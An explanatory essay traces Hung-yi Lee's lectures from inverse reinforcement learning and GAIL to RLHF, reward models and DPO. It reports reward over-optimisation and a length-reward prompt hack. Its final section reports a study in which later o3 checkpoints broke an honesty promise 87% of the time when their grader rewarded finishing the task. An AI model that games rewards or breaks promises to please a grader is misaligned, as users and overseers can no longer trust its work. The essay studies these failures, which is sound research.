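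Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, explains why matching the expert's feature totals is enough. If the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, two actors with the same totals earn the same reward, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng, whose paper Lee cites, proved that their version of the loop gets close to the expert's performance after a number of rounds that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. All of this depends on the features, which someone has to choose. If that person leaves out pedestrians, no weights will make the car avoid them.

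### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell asked which reward functions make a given policy optimal, and identified a more basic difficulty they called degeneracy. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* sets out the proof of the answer for rewards that depend only on the current state. An optimal action maximises the reward in that state plus the discounted value of what comes next. Since the reward is the same whichever action the agent picks, it drops out of the comparison. The expert's action therefore only has to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action would lead to.

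A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition for every policy, and so does any other constant, because the agent's actions then make no difference to the reward. Lee's version rules out constants by requiring the expert to score strictly higher than everyone else, but many candidates remain. Doubling w or adding a potential-based bonus of the kind used in reward shaping doesn't change how policies rank, so demonstrations in the same environment cannot distinguish any candidate from infinitely many others.

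According to Parr, Ng and Russell prefer rewards that make the expert's actions better than the alternatives by the widest margin, while capping the reward's size and penalizing complexity. This gives a definite answer, but the choice reflects the designer's taste rather than anything the expert did.

The ambiguity does little harm if the actor only works where the expert worked, but it matters when the learned reward is used in a new environment. In the car park, the weights (1, 0) and (1, −0.9) both put the expert above the untrained actor. In a tighter car park, the first would let the car shuffle into a space, while the second would make it avoid trying. More varied demonstrations help reduce the ambiguity. If the expert acts with a certain kind of randomness, demonstrations of the same goal in sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant.

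### When the teacher isn't the best

Real teachers also make mistakes, and a reward that makes a flawed demonstration the best possible one has to treat the flaws as goals. Maximum entropy IRL, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, relaxes the principle. It assumes that the expert produces a trajectory τ with probability

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z,

where Z adds up exp(R(τ)) over all possible trajectories so that the probabilities sum to 1. Good trajectories are likely, and worse ones are possible but exponentially rarer. If one trajectory earns 2 points less than another, the expert is about 7.4 times less likely to produce it. Training looks for the reward that makes the recorded demonstrations most probable. A constant reward no longer does well, because it makes aimless driving as likely as good driving.

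For a linear reward, the weights improve in the direction of the expert's features minus the model's expected features. This is Lee's update, except that it compares the expert with an actor that chooses somewhat randomly instead of always taking the best action. A student who has followed the 2017 slides therefore already knows most of the modern method.

In the slides, Parr asks students whether the assumption is reasonable. It is reasonable for slips, such as a shaky hand, but a driver's daily speeding isn't random noise around good driving, so the learned reward will favor speed. Finn and colleagues, who build on maximum entropy, note that it still leaves a great deal of ambiguity.

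### The actor as generator

Lee explains IRL by comparing it to generative adversarial networks (GANs), which his students had already learned about. In a GAN, a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to give real images high scores and generated ones low scores. The generator then changes its output to raise its score, and training alternates between the two. In IRL, the actor corresponds to the generator, the reward function to the discriminator, and the expert's trajectories to the real images.

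A GAN's generator can receive a gradient directly from the discriminator, but the actor has to learn by policy gradient because no gradient passes through the environment. In the 2017 slides, a trajectory's score is the average of the discriminator's scores for each step, so a single trajectory can contain both good and bad moves.

The method on those slides is GAIL, from Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). Ho and Ermon point out that IRL takes a lot of computation, because each change to the reward can require a whole new round of reinforcement learning, and that it produces a reward function, when people usually want an actor. They prove that running IRL and then training an actor on the resulting reward amounts to finding an actor that visits states and takes actions about as often as the expert does. A program can search for such an actor directly.

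GAIL's discriminator D(s, a) estimates the probability that a state and action came from the learner. In each round, the actor plays, D takes one training step towards distinguishing the actor's moves from the expert's, and the actor takes one step towards lowering log D. The expert therefore gets low scores, whereas Lee gives it high ones, but the procedure is otherwise the same. Ho and Ermon update the actor with TRPO, a predecessor of PPO that also limits how much the actor can change in one step. If the actor ends up matching the expert perfectly, the optimal D outputs 1/2 everywhere, so it is useless as a reward for training another agent.

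Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. The experts were programs trained on each task's true reward, and each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. All methods used networks of the same size. The table gives average scores for some of the tasks (higher is better).

| Task | Demonstrations | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
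| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |

Cloning needs many demonstrations to do what GAIL does with a few, as one would expect when errors compound. On the humanoid, cloning never passed 60% of the expert's performance, even with 240 demonstrations. Two older methods with linear rewards did well on simple tasks but worse than random on Ant, a four-legged walker with 111 numbers in each observation. Cloning did beat GAIL with 4 demonstrations on Reacher, where an arm moves to a target, and a bonus for randomness in the actor only raised GAIL's score there to −32.4.

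GAIL needs few demonstrations from the teacher but a lot of practice by the learner. For HalfCheetah, four demonstrations supplied about 200 state-action pairs, while the learner generated 25 million of its own. Ho and Ermon say this is comparable to what the experts had needed to learn from the true reward. Behavioral cloning needs no practice, so they suggest using it to initialize the actor. The experiment also provides little evidence about how GAIL handles imperfect teachers, because all the experts had been trained to do well on the same reward that was used to measure success.

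### Plates and almonds

In Guided Cost Learning, the robot example in both sets of Lee's slides, Finn and colleagues guided one arm of a two-armed PR2 robot through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each of two tasks. One task was placing a dish in a rack, and the other was pouring almonds from one cup into another that the robot had to find by camera.

The method is maximum entropy IRL with a neural network as the cost function. Its main obstacle is computing Z, a sum over all the trajectories a robot arm might take. Finn and colleagues estimate Z from the robot's own attempts, weighted by importance sampling. As the robot improves, more of its attempts are low-cost trajectories, which contribute most to Z. The method is called guided cost learning because the robot's practice guides the learning of the cost. The program updates the cost after each small improvement in the robot's behaviour, rather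 than waiting until the robot has mastered the current cost.

| Task and cost function | Earlier IRL method | Guided Cost Learning | New training on the finished cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dish rack, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, simpler cost | 0% | 0% | not tested |

The last column shows how well the learned cost transfers to new positions. In the dish rack task, the robot succeeded every time when trained from scratch on the finished cost with the slot in a new position. For pouring, success fell from 84.7% to 34% when the cost stayed fixed instead of continuing to adapt to the new cup position. Finn and colleagues think the demonstrations covered too little variation, so the cost explained them only locally. On hard tasks, they recommend keeping the trained actor and discarding the cost function. This somewhat weakens Lee's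 argument for learning the reward on the grounds that it is simpler.

Learning the cost still required domain knowledge. Finn and colleagues added a term that pushes the cost to fall steadily during each demonstration, assuming that the teacher is always making progress. When they tried to learn a cost directly from camera pixels, too many costs fitted the demonstrations and the attempt failed.

Another way to deal with flawed teachers is to ask people to score or compare performances. Parr gives the example of figure skating, where the judges announce a score for each performance but spectators don't know exactly what earned it. If the score is a weighted sum of features, ordinary linear regression can recover the weights. The skaters don't need to be good, because a fall with a low score is as informative as a clean jump with a high one. People can also say only which of two performances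 they prefer. Wei, in slides also titled *Imitation Learning*, lists reinforcement learning from human feedback as a form of inverse reinforcement learning because it learns from such preferences.

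## How does this material reappear in his teaching on human feedback?

In December 2017, five years before ChatGPT made such training famous, Lee taught students to train a chatbot on people's reactions. His slides for that lecture, *Improving Sequence Generation by GAN*, have a part titled "RL (human feedback)".

### Scoring a chatbot's replies

The chatbot receives an input h, which can include the conversation so far, and writes a reply x. A person then gives the reply a score, R(h, x). In Lee's example, answering "How are you?" with "Bye bye" earns −10, and answering "Hello" with "Hi" earns 3. Gradients can't pass through a person or an arcade game, so Lee uses policy gradient here too, with the reply in place of a game's trajectory.

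Before it collects any scores, the chatbot learns from recorded dialogues by maximum likelihood, which raises the probability of the replies people actually gave. Lee sets the two methods side by side:

| | Maximum likelihood | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Replies used for training | People's replies x̂ | The chatbot's own replies x |
| Weight of each reply | 1 | R(h, x) |
| Objective to maximise | (1/N) Σ log P(x̂ⁱ\|hⁱ) | (1/N) Σ R(hⁱ, xⁱ) log P(xⁱ\|hⁱ) |

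The first stage is hard to skip because a chatbot choosing at random from a vocabulary of 4,000 words would produce a particular three-word reply only once in 64 billion attempts, on average. It would have the same problem as the screw-bolting arm. Lee says only that the dialogues can give the chatbot a good starting point, so the comparison with the arm is an inference.

People's scores also go out of date, because the chatbot writes different replies after each update and those need scoring too. In *Improving Conditional Sequence Generative Adversarial Networks by Stepwise Evaluation*, Tuan and Lee (2018) tested similar training on a simple number task with 5,000 updates of 64 examples each. At one score per example, that would have required 320,000 human scores.

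Lee's 2017 slides therefore include several substitutes for the person. In what he calls "Alpha GO style training", after the Go program AlphaGo, two chatbots talk to each other and a formula scores their replies. Replies score higher if they are easy to answer, add something new and fit what came before. Another substitute is a classifier that rates how positive a reply sounds. A third is the discriminator of a GAN, which supplies a reward as it does in imitation learning.

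### A reply as an expert's trajectory

Near the end of his 2017 slides on *Imitation Learning*, Lee writes that "Maximum likelihood is behavior cloning." To show why, he breaks the reply "I am fine" into steps. Given the input "how are you", the expert's first action is "I". Given the input and "I", the next action is "am", and given the input and "I am", it is "fine". Each step pairs an observation with an expert's action, just as driving data pairs a video frame with the driver's steering.

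The faults of cloning carry over as well. In training, the network always continues a person's words, but in use it has to continue its own. One odd word can leave it with a half-sentence unlike any in the dialogues, just as a small steering error takes a car away from the recorded route. Tuan and Lee call this problem exposure bias. The statement about cloning is Lee's own, but the comparison between exposure bias and the driving problem is an inference, though a fairly direct one.

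Lee also links text generation directly to games in another version of the chatbot lecture, *RL and GAN for Sentence Generation and Chat-bot*. He first presents a game of Space Invaders, then a network writing a sentence. For the network, the observation is the words so far, the action is the next word, and the reward is 0 until the sentence ends. Lee adds that "any advanced RL techniques" can be used here, such as actor-critic.

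### What one word is worth

Tuan and Lee describe a single score at the end of a reply as a sparse reward. Suppose the input is "What is your name?" and the chatbot answers "I don't know", which gets a negative weight. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, so the update also makes the chatbot less likely to begin with "I". If it next tries "I am John", the positive weight makes "I" more likely again. These effects average out over enough samples, but until then training is unstable.

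Lee's remedy is to score each word by what tends to follow it. The program has the chatbot finish a sentence beginning with "I" several times and averages the discriminator's scores:

| Continuation | Score |
|---|---|
| I am John | 1.0 |
| I am happy | 0.1 |
| I don't know | 0.1 |
| I am superman | 0.8 |

The average is 0.5, so "I" is worth 0.5. This value is the Q(s, a) of Q-learning, with a word as the action. The same four sentences also show where the bad reply went wrong. Those beginning "I am" average 0.63 and the one beginning "I don't" scores 0.1, so "am" raises the average score by 0.13 and "don't" lowers it by 0.4.

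Finishing every partial sentence several times takes a lot of computation. Tuan and Lee's method, StepGAN, instead has the discriminator output a number after each word and uses the average as the score for the whole reply. They write that this implicitly shapes the rewards into every time step, so Lee himself makes the connection with reward shaping. In dialogue training, StepGAN ran about five times as fast as the sampling method with five continuations per word.

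On one of his 2017 slides, Lee reports a human evaluation in which maximum likelihood scored 52.6%, SeqGAN (a GAN trained by policy gradient) 56.9% and a method called ESGAN 60.9%. He credits Tuan with the results but doesn't explain on the slide what the percentages measure. Neither those figures nor the name ESGAN appears in the 2018 paper's results, so the paper may describe a different experiment. In the paper, five judges assessed 200 examples. They marked whether each reply was coherent with the input and ranked the replies by how much information they contained. Tuan and Lee converted the ranks to a scale from 0 to 100%.

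| Method | Coherence | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 50.52% | 42.6% |
| SeqGAN | 46.25% | 56.4% |
| StepGAN, earlier words weighted more | 44.96% | 60.4% |

Cloning produced the most coherent replies and StepGAN the most informative. This is partly because the cloned chatbot gave 115,688 stock replies, such as "I don't know" and "I'm sorry", which fit almost any input, while StepGAN gave 51,318. Lee's slide gives a single percentage, which can't show this trade-off.

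### From web text to human judgement

Lee's later lectures on ChatGPT keep the same order, with imitation first and scores afterwards, but the imitation stage is much larger. In slides from his 2023 course, *Chat-GPT 背後的關鍵技術* ("The key technology behind ChatGPT"), a network first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in huge amounts of web text, which is called pre-training. People then write example answers for it to imitate. In the last stage they only judge its answers, which Lee calls the less laborious way to teach.

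Pre-training alone produces a network that continues text but doesn't necessarily answer questions. It may reply with another question when asked for Taiwan's highest mountain, Yushan. The written answers used in instruction fine-tuning are too few to train a network on their own. Lee's 2024 slides on instruction fine-tuning describe a network that learns the rule "if the question contains 'most', answer Yushan". The rule fits the training data perfectly, but the network would also answer "Yushan" when asked for the world's deepest ocean trench. A network that starts from pre-trained parameters and stays close to them is less likely to adopt such a rule.

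Lee's 2024 slides, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, return to Go to explain the last stage of training a language model. An unfinished sentence corresponds to an unfinished game, and the next token to the next move. AlphaGo first imitated human games, much as a language model imitates human text in its first two stages, and then improved by reinforcement learning. Lee gives two reasons for adding reinforcement learning to language models too. People can often recognise a good poem they couldn't have written, and a score applies to the whole answer, whereas imitation works one token at a time.

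Lee's autumn 2025 lecture shows why the second reason matters. A user asks for help with something bad, and the reference answer is 我不可以教你, "I can't teach you". The reply 我很可以教你, "I can certainly teach you", differs by one token. If the network instead gives the refusal without its first token, 我 ("I"), the meaning is the same but the tokens no longer match the reference answer position by position. Imitation therefore scores the harmful reply as nearly right and the harmless one as completely wrong, while a person would give them −1 and +1. The example is simplified, because supervised training supplies the correct earlier tokens at each step, but it repeats Lee's 2017 complaint that cloning penalises errors in speech and gesture equally.

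In the same lecture, Lee refers students to "Machine Learning 2021" for the general theory and to his older recordings for policy gradient (2016) and PPO (2018). He clearly regards RLHF as an application of what he had already taught.

### The reward model

The rules of Go determine who won, but a language model's answers need a person to judge them, and people have limited time. Developers therefore train a reward model to imitate human preferences, which Lee calls learning from a "virtual human". The reward model can pick the best of several answers to show a user or supply the reward for training.

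The training data are comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same input and chooses the better one, x⁺, over the other, x⁻. The usual loss for the reward model r is

−log σ(r(h, x⁺) − r(h, x⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The formula assumes that a person prefers x⁺ with probability equal to σ of the difference in scores, so a lead of 2 points means an 88% chance. This is the maximum entropy IRL assumption applied to a choice between two candidates. The loss is 0.69 when the reward model gives both answers the same score, 0.13 when the better answer leads by 2 points, and 2.13 when it trails by 2.

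The language model P then trains to maximise

E[r(h, x)] − β KL(P, P₀),

where P₀ is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. PPO's own penalty limits each update, but many small updates can still add up to a large change. The penalty here always measures the distance from the same starting point. With β = 0.1, making an answer 100 times as likely as it was under P₀ costs 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46 points, so it pays only if the reward model rates the answer sufficiently above the alternatives.

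### Where the parallel with imitation breaks down

RLHF learns a reward from comparisons between answers, whereas the inverse reinforcement learning in Lee's earlier lectures learns it from expert demonstrations. In the University of Utah course slides *Large Language Models and RL from Human Feedback*, Brown moves from cloning to inverse reinforcement learning, then asks, "What if I can't demonstrate something?" and offers comparisons as the solution. The language model may have written both of the answers being compared, and both may be poor, so Lee's principle that the teacher is always the best no longer applies.

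The reward also changes less often with human feedback than with a discriminator. Lee notes in 2017 that training a chatbot with a discriminator is "different from typical RL" because the discriminator keeps updating. If the chatbot finds a trick that earns high scores, the next update can lower the score for it. A reward model usually stays fixed while the language model trains, so the trick keeps working until somebody collects new comparisons.

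Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Lee's 2024 slides mention, removes the separate reinforcement learning step. The objective with the KL penalty has an exact solution,

P(x|h) = P₀(x|h) exp(r(h, x)/β) / Z(h),

where Z(h) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(h, x) = β log(P(x|h)/P₀(x|h)) + β log Z(h). When this goes into the reward model's loss, Z(h) cancels because both answers have the same input, which leaves

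−log σ(β log[P(x⁺|h)/P₀(x⁺|h)] − β log[P(x⁻|h)/P₀(x⁻|h)]).

Developers can minimise this loss directly on the recorded comparisons. McGill University's *COMP579, Lecture 24* (2024) describes DPO as replacing the complex reinforcement learning part with a simple weighted maximum-likelihood objective. In 2025, Lee claims that reinforcement learning has the advantage of training the model on answers it has just produced. DPO in this form gives up that advantage because the model learns from a fixed set of answers.

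### Learning too much from a virtual human

Lee warns in 2024 that learning too much from the virtual human is harmful, and cites a 2020 study of summarisation by Stiennon and colleagues. In that study, training against a reward model improved the summaries at first. With further training, the reward model's predicted ratings kept rising, but people liked the summaries less.

One of Lee's examples shows, probably by accident, how a reward can mislead. When asked for the world's highest mountain, a language model gets a low score for "I don't know" and a high score for "the Himalayas". The Himalayas are a mountain range, and Lee gives the answer as Everest in his fine-tuning slides from the same year. A reward model that scored answers this way would teach a language model to give a confident answer that is close but wrong rather than admit it doesn't know.

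Lee's 2024 slides on prompting give a clearer case. Members of his group used reinforcement learning to find a prompt that would make the language model GPT-3 write longer answers. One language model proposed prompts, and the length of GPT-3's answers served as the reward. The search found "ways ways ways ways", repeated over and over. The prompt is meaningless, but the reward didn't require it to make sense, so the fault lay in the choice of goal rather than in the search.

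In 2017, Lee had shown a milder case with the classifier that rewards positive replies. A chatbot trained on it gave a positive reply, "i love you so much", to a message about learning and self-improvement. Lee doesn't present either example as a warning about reward models, so that connection is an inference.

Even a more accurate reward model would leave some problems, because people disagree about what a good answer is. If a user asks how to make gunpowder and the language model refuses, a reward model for safety gives the refusal a high score, while one for helpfulness gives it a low score. Lee also asks what to do when people can't judge an answer or judge it wrongly, but leaves the question open.

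### AI judges and checkable answers

Human effort is the other constraint. Lee's 2023 slides on AI feedback, *ChatGPT的自我反省* ("ChatGPT's self-reflection"), include Constitutional AI, a method in which a large language model (LLM) criticises and revises its own draft before anyone sees it. Lee describes the change as a move from "Human-in-the-loop" to "LLM-in-the-loop". In his 2024 and 2025 teaching, language models also supply the feedback for reinforcement learning. He justifies this by arguing that criticising an answer is easier than producing one.

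He illustrates this with an old puzzle about chickens and rabbits that have 35 heads and 94 feet between them. Finding the answer takes some algebra, but anyone can reject "20 chickens and 20 rabbits", because that makes 40 heads. The argument is weaker for a poem or a medical opinion, where a critic may share the writer's mistakes.

A short program could check the answer to the puzzle, so it doesn't need a critic to judge its quality. Developers now use such checks as rewards. Benyou Wang's *Lecture 6-1* (2025) quotes the team behind the Chinese language model Qwen, which used an accuracy verifier for mathematics problems instead of a traditional reward model. This makes training a language model more like training a program to play Go, where the rules supply the reward. In April 2025, Lee gave a lecture on where AI's reasoning ability comes from as part of his course *Machine Learning 2025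 Spring* (2025).

In his autumn 2025 lecture, Lee argues that reinforcement learning suits mathematics because a teacher's method may not suit the student. A language model that tends to use method A may learn little from copying a solution by method B, but it can practise and keep whatever works. He also points out that only the result is checked at this stage, not the process. A wrong derivation that happens to end in the right number therefore gets full marks.

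### Serving the user or the grader

All of these warnings concern rewards that differ from what people want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a problem that can arise even when the reward is accurate, in which a language model learns to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what users and developers want, nobody can tell such a model from one that serves them.

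To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs. They took checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents, such as articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two. Both copies then did a coding task that made them choose between keeping a promise to be honest and finishing the job. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

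| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints also sided more with the grader on harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. Conflicts that didn't involve the grader showed little or no such trend.

The documents had to give the grader and the leadership opposite preferences. In preliminary tests with only one authority, models assumed that the others agreed with it, so a change in behaviour didn't reveal whom they were trying to please. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified whom the model was trained to please every time.

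This goes further than Lee's warning about the virtual human. Developers can reduce over-optimisation by improving the reward model or stopping earlier, but a better grader would still give full marks to a model that only wants to please it. The evidence comes from a single run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The grader in the documents was an automated code grader, so the experiment doesn't show that training on human preferences has the same effect.
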